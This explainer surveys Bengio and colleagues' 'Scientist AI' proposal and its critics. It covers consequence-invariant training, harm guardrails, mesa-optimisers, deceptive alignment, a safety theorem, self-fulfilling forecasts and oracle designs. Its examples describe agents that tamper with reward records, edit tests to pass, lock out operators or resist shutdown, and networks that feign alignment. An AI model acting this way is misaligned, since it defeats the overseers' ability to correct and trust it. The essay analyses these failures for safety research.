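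for every such relabelling that leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. An objective that secretly favoured heads would fail, because the swap would change the score. The update rule has to treat Q and σQ alike as well. The definition is silent about future events that the past already determines, since no permitted relabelling can change them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the property is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour, although they believe that developers could choose an objective that has it by construction.

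One proposed way to build such training is to have the Predictor learn its explanations from past data only, and then derive forecasts from them. The training program prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan across several answers.

### Why a loss is not a reward

The design relies on this training method to answer the argument from reward. In reinforcement learning, an action can raise the recorded reward by changing the world. In consequence-invariant training, the score for an answer depends only on the question, the answer, the prior and a fixed dataset. An answer that gave the Predictor control of every computer on Earth would get the same score as an identical answer that nobody read. Premise 2, that controlling the reward channel would earn more than doing the task,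 is therefore false for this system. Premise 3 doesn't apply, because the system has no future reward to protect from shutdown.

The Predictor's score, called the loss, is also a number in a computer's memory, and lower is better. One objection is therefore that the Predictor might overwrite its loss with a 0, just as an agent might overwrite its reward with a 1.

The two cases differ in how the training program uses the number. If a model overwrote a reward of 0 with a 1, REINFORCE would strengthen the behaviour that changed the reward.

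Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to a statement that the dataset records as true. With the logarithmic loss common in machine learning, the loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The program updates the weights using the slope of the loss, not the loss itself. The slope is −1/0.7, or about −1.43, and because it is negative, the update raises the answer towards 1. The program calculates the slope from the answer and the record, so if something overwrote the stored 0.36 with a 0, the slope and the update would stay the same.

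The Predictor could affect the update only by altering the record, the slope or its own weights. During training its outputs are only probabilities for the program to read, so it would need something like a hardware fault to do this. Even if it set every slope to zero, the weights would stay the same, so the program wouldn't correct the tampering or make it more likely.

Ordinary pretraining works in much the same way, so the argument from reward is also weak when applied to a plain pretrained language model. The ban on feedback deals with reward and the contextualised data is meant to deal with imitation, so a developer could adopt one without the other.

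A trained network might still come to care about its loss. The training data are equally consistent with the goals "estimate what is true" and "get a low loss", just as the rewards in the video game were consistent with both seeking the coin and reaching the end of the level. A network with the second goal could act like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which would feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare and that nothing in training favours them, and they offer a bound on the probability of getting one.

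### The guardrail

The Predictor answers every valid question, and the scaffold decides whether to release the answer. The scaffold does take consequences into account, but in ordinary code that people can inspect.

The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as a serious injury. The scaffold then asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it doesn't. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)):

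increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

If the increase is at least a threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction". A fall in risk counts as an increase of zero. For instance, if the chance of a serious injury is 1% without the answer and 1.5% with it, the increase is 0.41. The scaffold withholds the answer if α is 0.3 and releases it if α is 0.5.

The same kind of check can apply to an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the harm it might cause, and the scaffold blocks the action if the risk is too high. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) emphasises using this check on models that companies already run.

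On the log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 1.5% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, although the second adds twenty times as much risk. A threshold strict enough to block answers that cause the second rise will therefore also block many that make a rare harm only slightly more likely. That may be right for a catastrophe but excessive for minor injuries, so the threshold has to depend on how severe the harm is.

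Small increases can also add up. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.04 would each stay below a threshold of 0.05. If their effects added, they would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk from a whole deployment. They suggest that a scaffold could keep a running budget, but they leave the details to future work.

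The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about how to make a poison, but not for a paramedic's question about a dose. Bengio and colleagues say that cases like the paramedic's need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a safe action to fall back on.

The design also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect one is good enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. This is less reassuring when the guardrail is checking an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow.

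### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the design. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In February 2026, while LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that part of this will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

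The published results are still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and LawZero doesn't appear to have published tests of a working Scientist AI by early December 2026. Its researchers have studied existing language models, for example in a 2026 paper led by Damiano Fornasiere on whether models can detect noise that experimenters add to their internal activity. Bengio and colleagues cite an early implementation of training towards a posterior, which Tristan Deleu and colleagues used in 2022 to learn causal structures.

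| Part of the design | What the 2026 paper requires | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Each record is a factual observation, or a communication act with its source, venue and date | An algorithm that does the labelling |
| Training objective | It is zero only at the posterior and ignores the effects of deployment | An efficient way to approximate the posterior with reliable uncertainty |
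| Hidden variables | The Explainer includes the truth of every reported claim | Evidence that the variables keep their intended meaning |
| Guardrail | It compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it | A tested way to share the total risk limit among many answers |

The labelling algorithm may be the most important gap in the design. People couldn't label a pretraining dataset of trillions of tokens by hand. A language model is the obvious tool, but it might introduce the errors and human biases that the labels are supposed to guard against. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional mistakes, and would handle them with data-quality checks and more cautious answers. They don't rule out deliberate attacks on the labelling system.

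The full design would also be expensive for LawZero to build, because it doesn't start from a pretrained language model. But Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualised data as an experiment. This would be a relatively cheap way to test whether the method makes answers more accurate, although the model might keep some of the habits it learned by imitation.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the design could be at least as capable as a language model. Contextualised data contain everything in the original text, plus the labels. A Predictor that had learned them well could in principle estimate the next token too, because "the next word is 'safe'" is a statement with a probability like any other. They haven't tested whether current training methods would achieve this. If those methods did, a scaffold could use the Predictor to imitate people again.

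## Whether a predictor can acquire goals

The Scientist AI's training gives the Predictor no reward for affecting the world, but the trained network could still contain a process that pursues a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this might happen. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, although its designer was. Training is a search through possible weights. If it finds weights that make the network run such a search itself, the network is an inner optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

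Hubinger and colleagues take most of their examples from reinforcement learning, but they think any sufficiently flexible learned system could in principle develop such a search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same point about networks that learn to predict the next word.

### Why low error could favour an inner search

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards inner search with a toy model. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits to every task, and the rest on tuning habits, which it has to divide among N different tasks. Each task then gets

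(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits and each bit of internal search takes 10 of them. With two tasks, putting all the bits into habits gives each task 500, while putting them all into search gives each only 100. With 1,000 tasks, habits give each task 1 bit and search still gives 100. The model makes many questionable simplifications, as its inventors say, but it suggests that a greater variety of tasks favours search. The Predictor has to estimate the probability of almost any statement, so it would have an enormous number of tasks.

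Search is also compact. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might find the general program even if the training data contained only one maze.

Predicting people may also make the Predictor more likely to acquire goals. To estimate whether Company X's product is safe, the Predictor has to model what the company wants and how it plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about people's planning could reuse the same machinery to make its own plans. They also think that predicting human behaviour might require something like human judgement, including motives.

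Some features of the Scientist AI make this less likely. Inner search is easier for a network that can store intermediate results, and the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. Developers can also put the search in ordinary code outside the network, as the scaffold does with some of it, which should leave less for the network to do.

### What the search would aim for

An inner search would be harmless if it looked only for accurate answers, but its objective has to match the training objective only on the training data. The two can differ on other data, as they did for the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

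Turner made the same point against the argument from reward. If rewarding a system for finished tasks does not show that it wants reward, then penalizing a system for inaccuracy does not show that it wants accuracy, or that it wants nothing. The training signal alone is therefore weak evidence of either safety or danger.

The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network gives accurate answers to keep training from changing its objective. Its loss would be as low as an honest network's, so which kind training produced would depend on how common each is among accurate networks, and on whether gradient descent favors one for some other reason.

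### The safety theorem

A 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues puts an upper limit on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, whatever its internal workings. They do not try to prove that inner optimisers will never appear. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers. A predictor with strange internal goals is not dangerous in this sense if its guardrail still works.

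The theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined over the predictors that developers would get if they set a network's weights at random, as they do before training, a vast number of times. These predictors would then be sorted into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors in a band, across all bands and all points in training.

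Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at any given level of loss.

| C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | One in a million |
| 100 million | One in ten |
| 1 billion | 1, which rules nothing out |

The proof is short. At every step, the predictor in training belongs to some band. In each band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the assumption about enrichment, the increase in the dangerous share that C_bad measures. They formally require only that C_bad be finite, but the table shows that a finite value can still be far too large. The theorem is reassuring only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell.

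They also offer a fallback argument that does not depend on enrichment. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach the Bayesian posterior, so it would be safe if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. But real training stops well before that limit.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to approve a harmful reply at 100 critical moments for each user, a total of 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem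 does not depend on independence.

An internal goal, however, would make the mistakes dependent on one another. A single rule that lowered a network's harm estimates for this chatbot could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million had such a rule, R_shell would be at least one in a million, no matter how many mistakes the harm required. A single rule is also much simpler to represent than 10,000 separate errors, so it would probably be far more common than the calculation suggests.

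An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats each query as a separate direction in which a predictor can deviate from the posterior. If there are a million queries, 10,000 of them relevant to the harm, and deviations are equally likely in every direction, the relevant queries account for 1% of the total squared deviation on average. By the appendix's formula, at most about one predictor in 10⁸⁵⁰ would have 2% or more of its squared deviation on those queries.

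Real networks use the same weights to answer many queries, so their deviations are not spread evenly like this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful deviations could stop being rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which the weights can change a great deal with little effect on the loss. Harmful errors may also barely affect the average loss. An error that adds 5 units of loss on one query in a million raises the average by only 0.000005. Safety questions therefore need a minimum weight in training. The paper requires such a minimum but does not specify its size.

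Nobody can measure R_shell by drawing networks at random, because R_shell includes the share of accurate networks that are dangerous, and random drawing would almost never produce an accurate network. A network that guessed would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering all of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the Predictor has to do well on vastly more.

### Whether training favours the dangerous ones

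The case for a small C_bad starts from the fact that training gets no signal about consequences. The training program can use information such as the Predictor's remaining errors and the slope of the loss, but nothing labels a predictor as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if this information happened to reveal where they were. They think it would be surprising if it revealed much about such a small and specific group.

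They expect the logarithm of the enrichment to grow with the number of harm-related errors, not with the much larger number of possible queries. Even this growth could be enough to cancel the rarity. In the geometric example, cancelling it completely would take an enrichment of 10⁸⁵⁰, which is an increase of only about 0.2 in the natural logarithm for each of the 10,000 relevant queries. If there were many more queries in total and harm still required the same 2% share, the rarity would be much greater, and the enrichment might not cancel it. The conclusion therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

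Research on why trained networks work well on new data gives some evidence about how much gradient descent favours particular solutions. The "volume hypothesis" is that the networks work well mainly because most weight settings that fit the training data also work well on new data. If this is true, drawing weights at random until some fit the training data should work about as well as gradient descent. C_bad compares the same two methods, but for danger instead of good performance.

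*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how many weight settings of binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning usually did better on new data than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as training data grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for neural networks, random sampling does worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) attributes much of generalisation to volume but accepts that gradient descent has further biases.

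These results suggest that gradient descent favours some solutions over others at equal training error, by an amount that depends on the architecture and the data. The shrinking advantage in the binary networks is mildly encouraging for a Predictor trained on a huge dataset. But good test accuracy is already common among networks that fit the data, so training cannot make it much more common. If half of all randomly drawn networks that fit the data work well on new data, training can at most double that share. The same experiment could easily miss a rare property that training made a million times more common, from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

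Training could also make dangerous predictors more common without any information about harm. Suppose that, among random networks with a given loss, one in a million contains an inner search, and one in a thousand of those has a harmful objective. The dangerous share is then one in a billion. If gradient descent nearly always produced networks with an inner search, because search is a good way to become accurate, the dangerous share would rise about a millionfold, to one in a thousand, even though training never favoured a harmful objective over a harmless one.

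Gradient descent could also miss a complex search, even one that would have been very accurate when finished. It improves a network by small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a search might bring no benefit until much of it was in place.

Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among many networks with similar loss, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. They could also check whether the slopes and errors used in training predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest C_bad is large. Failing to find dangerous predictors would not prove that they are rare, since the search could have missed them.

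### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may hold information that its answers do not reflect. For example, it might detect from a pattern in a laboratory's readings that someone swapped the samples, and still give the answer that most readers of the lab's report would give. Paul Christiano and two colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. If the network contains evidence of danger that its estimates do not reflect, a guardrail based on those estimates is of little use.

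The Scientist AI is meant to reduce the problem because users can ask about the facts themselves, not just what people would say, and because the Explainer states the hidden facts behind an answer. If the best explanation for some evidence involved a person or program with a hidden plan, that explanation should appear among the Explainer's proposals, where people could inspect it.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve ELK. A network could hold information in a form that none of the Explainer's sentences would express. It could also contain an inner optimiser that gave coherent explanations while distorting only the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a network would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which is improbable under the theorem. This reply therefore depends on the same assumption of limited enrichment.

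In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that this is enough for safety. Withholding is often the safer error when the system's answer shows its uncertainty, but it may not be for rare harms. Suppose a kind of harm follows one request in 10,000, and the network contains information that should raise the estimate for a particular request to 50%. If that information does not affect the answer, the Predictor may give the usual estimate of one in 10,000, and the guardrail will let the request through. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their convergence assumption, confident errors like this become vanishingly rare with enough computation. Individual errors could still remain after any finite amount.

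### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem covers harm that comes from the Predictor's own misalignment. Several other routes to harm fall outside it.

| Excluded cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Someone uses honest answers to plan an attack |
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computation | The Predictor underestimates a drug's side effects |
| Dangers that the posterior itself misses | No record in the dataset hints at a contaminant |
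| A manipulated prior or dataset | Someone selects true records that lead to harmful advice |
| Adversarial questions | An attacker finds wording that produces a false estimate |
| Agents built on the Predictor | A scaffold pursues a badly chosen goal |
| Several Predictors interacting | Answers that are safe separately cause harm together |

The argument for a small R_shell also fails for any harm that a single wrong answer could cause, because such a harm needs no coordination. The theorem does not show that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a long deployment within the limit, so developers have to establish that separately.

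In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio likewise said that the guarantee concerns only what the AI might do because of its own implicit goals, not what people might do with it. He added that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control.

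### Criticism of the proposal

Bengio and colleagues summarised their 2025 paper in a forum post, and readers disagreed about how likely a predictor is to become an agent. One critic liked the direction but thought that the proposed protections would all fail at superhuman ability. The critic suggested that a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it has learned to itself. The critic also worried that several theories could fit the data equally well, which would let a very capable system choose the one whose answers suited it.

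The 2026 paper partly answers the worry about competing theories. The exact posterior gives each theory a definite weight, so a predictor that relied too heavily on one of them would make an error that the training objective penalises. But a real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues again rely on harmful patterns of error being rare.

A defender of the proposal replied that the type of training affects how much agency to expect. At one extreme is a system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions a second. At the other is a system scored only on its outputs, regardless of their effects. Today's language models fall in between, since they learn from shorter tasks with weaker links to the outside world. The defender accepted that an agent could still arise by accident in the second kind of system, but thought it much less likely. This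 seems right, and it is compatible with Turner's point, because a signal can make some goals less likely without determining which goal a system ends up with. But the comparison doesn't show that the probability is low enough to rely on for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Another reader pointed out that the comparison might change if developers have to reach a fixed level of ability. Predictors could lose some of their advantage if they need more computing power than agents to reach that level, and if more computing power makes inner agency more likely. As an extreme example, the reader described a developer who draws random weights until some give a low loss. This method uses no feedback from the world, but the reader doubted that anyone would think it safer. R_shell describes the output of the same method, so anyone who agrees with the reader has reason to doubt that R_shell is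 small.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting. Observations may show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other. A reader replied that an AI could still use the fact that causes come before effects, and could learn from the causal language people use. The dataset can also include the results of experiments people have already run, so the Predictor need not run them itself. But someone still has to choose new experiments. If developers trained the Predictor on the results of its own choices, they would bring back the feedback that the design excludes, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

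The same essay warns that training on human data brings back the malicious characters found in human writing. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a theory fitted the evidence well, it should also raise the estimated risk of harm and make the guardrail stricter. This is a reasonable answer for the exact posterior, but it does not settle how a network behaves while it is still learning to approximate that posterior.

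### Failure modes across alignment methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. They did this because developers may want to use several methods as backups for one another. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of all ten failing is 10%.

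The table gives their assessments of Scientist AI and of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Condition | Could defeat human feedback? | Could defeat Scientist AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or weaker performance | No | Yes |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Unclear |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in training | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Unclear |
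| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | No |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | Yes | No |

The table lists one definite failure mode for Scientist AI and five for human feedback. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to use it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it. Bengio doesn't expect it to be less capable, but this hasn't been tested.

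The comparison is less favourable to Scientist AI than it appears in the table. Dung and Mai mark extreme ability as unclear in the table but count it as a failure mode in the text, because agency might emerge "almost inevitably" in sufficiently capable systems. They argue that Scientist AI avoids deceptive alignment because a system without agency cannot deceive in this way, and that it avoids dangerous generalisation because the design aims to remove agency altogether. If agency did emerge, neither reason would hold, and Scientist AI could fail in the same conditions as the methods it is meant to back up.

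## What happens when predictions are used

Even if the Predictor has no goals, people will act on its answers, and programmers can write code that does so automatically. Steering could return because forecasts can bring about the events they describe and a short program can turn a predictor into an agent.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose depositors watch a published forecast of the probability that their bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, most of them leave their money in the bank, and it has a 30% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. The only published forecasts that would be correct are therefore 30% and 95%.

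Log loss is the rain forecaster's logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. It rewards an honest forecast when the probability is fixed, but here the probability depends on the forecast.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A system selected for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore favour the collapse. Even the incorrect forecast of 60% scores better than the correct one of 30%, because it starts a run on the bank and makes the result easier to predict. The selection pressure is towards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are harmful, so it would also favour a forecast that made the bank almost certain to survive.

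In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) traces the problem to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether a public prediction of a social event could be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a correct prediction exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the published number. If they don't, a correct prediction may not exist. For example, a regulator might rescue any bank whose published risk of failure is 50% or more. If a rescue cuts the risk to 10%, and banks that aren't rescued have a 70% risk, then any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

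### Answers that nobody reads

An early remedy was the counterfactual oracle, where "oracle" means an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about it: it is extremely intelligent, wants reward and would manipulate its users into releasing it if that paid. With some small probability, their system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise it shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

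I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if not, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a score whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting a world in which nobody reads its answer. If depositors who see no forecast stay calm, it will answer 30%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point as a diagram with no path from the actual state of the world to the reward.

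Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. To be correct once published, the forecast would have had to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

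Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer is no longer in the world it describes. This is a good objection if an investor wants to know what the company will earn, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. In the regulator example, the useful number is 70%, the risk if nobody intervenes, even though publishing it makes it wrong.

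The counterfactual oracle also has practical limits. It learns only from hidden answers, and an automatic system has to be able to check them. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Users also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users see every real answer.

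Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of answers. This would stop the oracle from writing a persuasive message but wouldn't prevent a bank run. If the oracle can say only whether the bank will fail, "yes" comes true 95% of the time and "no" only 70%.

### Publication as an action

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking the system counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer immediately. They warned that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, its probability is zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Hidden influences could then determine which answer the system gives.

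The 2026 design asks the Predictor what would happen if the scaffold published a particular number. For the bank, the answers are 0.30 if it publishes 30%, 0.95 if it publishes 60% or 95%, and 0.30 if it publishes nothing. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold then looks for a forecast q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(failure | do(publish q))

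Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" marks publication as an action rather than evidence. If the Predictor treated a published 95% as evidence, it might infer that a careful forecaster had found something wrong in the bank's accounts. An action can change the Predictor's expectations about what happens next, but not its beliefs about the past.

Both 30% and 95% satisfy the equation. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. Under that rule, the scaffold would publish 30%. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest mismatch.

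The rules must be chosen carefully, because the ones Bengio and colleagues suggest can conflict. In the regulator example, publishing a number just under 50% gives the smallest mismatch between the forecast and the resulting risk, but the regulator would then do nothing and the bank would have a 70% chance of failing. Publishing 50% would trigger the rescue but overstate the remaining risk by 40 percentage points. A better scaffold might publish both conditional forecasts, 70% without a rescue and 10% with one. The rule "publish the consistent forecast with the smallest expected error" looks harmless but would lead to the bank run. An auditor could find that rule in the code much more easily than the same preference learned by a neural network.

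Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. It reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all or part of it. The system starts with the probability when there is no forecast, adds the probability that would result from publishing that number, and continues until nothing new appears. For the bank, it starts at 30%, finds that publishing 30% leads to 30%, and stops. Heitzig's example is a startup whose chance of success is 40% with no forecast. Repeated forecasts lower it through 31% and 27% towards 10%, so the set leaves out 80% and 90%, which are also self-fulfilling. A more even-handed version includes them and reports everything from 10% to 90%.

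The method depends on how people react when no forecast is published. If the system normally publishes a forecast for every bank, a missing one could alarm depositors as much as a bad one. The calculation would then stay at its starting value of 95%. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a similar weakness, because its design assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option.

### Choosing versions and retraining

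The 2026 rules prevent a training run from rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its published answers, but developers also learn from results after release. Suppose a company has two complete forecasting systems that fit past data equally well. For banks like the one above, system A publishes 30% and system B publishes 95%. If the company tries each on 20 such banks, B will have the lower total loss about 98% of the time. The company will then probably keep B if it chooses by track record, even though B causes bank runs and training rewarded neither system for causing them.

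The ban on feedback from the world already prevents developers from selecting in this way, but Bengio and colleagues can't impose the ban on customers, who may choose a forecasting service by its published record. A responsible company would also select by results, because it would withdraw a version that had contributed to a disaster.

The amount of selection matters. If a company trains 100 versions independently and keeps one, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most 100 times the chance for a single version. This would be tolerable if the chance for a single version were one in a billion, as in the optimistic example for the safety theorem. But if the company trained another 100 versions from each winner, the factors of 100 could multiply, and five rounds could be enough to offset those one-in-a-billion odds. Systems that start bank runs may not be rare to begin with, so even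 one round of selection could easily favour them.

Unlike selection by results, retraining on later data doesn't by itself favour the collapse, but it can make a small early error permanent. Suppose developers add the outcomes to the next dataset but leave out the published forecasts. If the first version publishes a forecast of 45%, then 30% of the banks fail, and the next version learns to forecast 30%. If the first version publishes a forecast of 55%, then 95% fail, and the next version learns to forecast 95%. Further retraining leaves either forecast unchanged.

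The Scientist AI design permits retraining on later outcomes. To avoid this trap, the training data must also record what the system published, so the new Predictor can learn that the forecast helped cause the failures. Even then, if every bank received a forecast of 95%, the data wouldn't show what would have happened after a forecast of 30%. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and including the results in the training data. That could teach the Predictor that such effects exist, but it is less likely to teach it how depositors at real banks would react.

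### From answers to actions

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe the design as pursuing intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. A simple loop can supply both. It lists possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal G, carries out the best and repeats the process with the new observations:

next action = the action a with the highest Q(G | do(a))

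The Predictor still only estimates probabilities, but the system as a whole now chooses actions for their effects, so it is an agent. Whether it has a reason to tamper depends on how the programmer writes the goal. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the Predictor gives these estimates:

| Action | Probability that the stored result is 1 | Probability that the bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 60% | 60% |
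| Edit the tests | 90% | 5% |
| Seize the record and lock out the operators | 97% | 5% |

If the goal is a stored result of 1, the loop takes control of the record, which recreates the incentive in the argument from reward even though nobody has trained anything on reward. If the goal is a fixed bug, the loop repairs the code. But under either goal, if the operators are about to switch the system off before it finishes, disabling the switch would raise the probability of success. A better goal can therefore remove the incentive to tamper with the record without removing the incentive to resist shutdown.

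The loop has an advantage over an agent trained on reward, because people can read its goal and set its deadline. They can also use the Predictor to check whether a proposed action would disable the switch, and block the action if so. This works only if they think to check and the Predictor's prediction is accurate.

A programmer could instead ask what someone would probably have done, given that the goal was achieved. This keeps the system closer to ordinary behaviour. Suppose people in this situation repair the code 98.9% of the time, edit the tests 1% of the time and seize the record 0.1% of the time. With the success rates above for a stored result of 1, a plan drawn at random from the successful cases would be an honest repair about 98% of the time. But if the bug is so hard that only one repair attempt in 10,000 succeeds, about 89% of the successful cases involve editing the tests and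 10% involve seizing the record. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that drawing plans that are likely to succeed can mimic reward maximisation, and that a goal that is hard to achieve safely pushes the system towards loopholes.

### Tools, agents and guardrails

People have debated for years whether to build AI that only gives advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people discussing AI risk had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps, for example, finds a route and displays it, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a much more intelligent system could work the same way.

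Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete such tools, partly because agents are faster. If a person spends a minute approving each step of a 1,000-step job, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. Branwen also argued that agents can learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. On this view, people who want the best results will keep giving their tools more freedom until the tools are agents.

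So far, companies have moved in the direction Gwern expected. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents, and Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that decide how to reach a goal. This supports Gwern's prediction about what companies would build, but it doesn't show that a predictor must be less capable.

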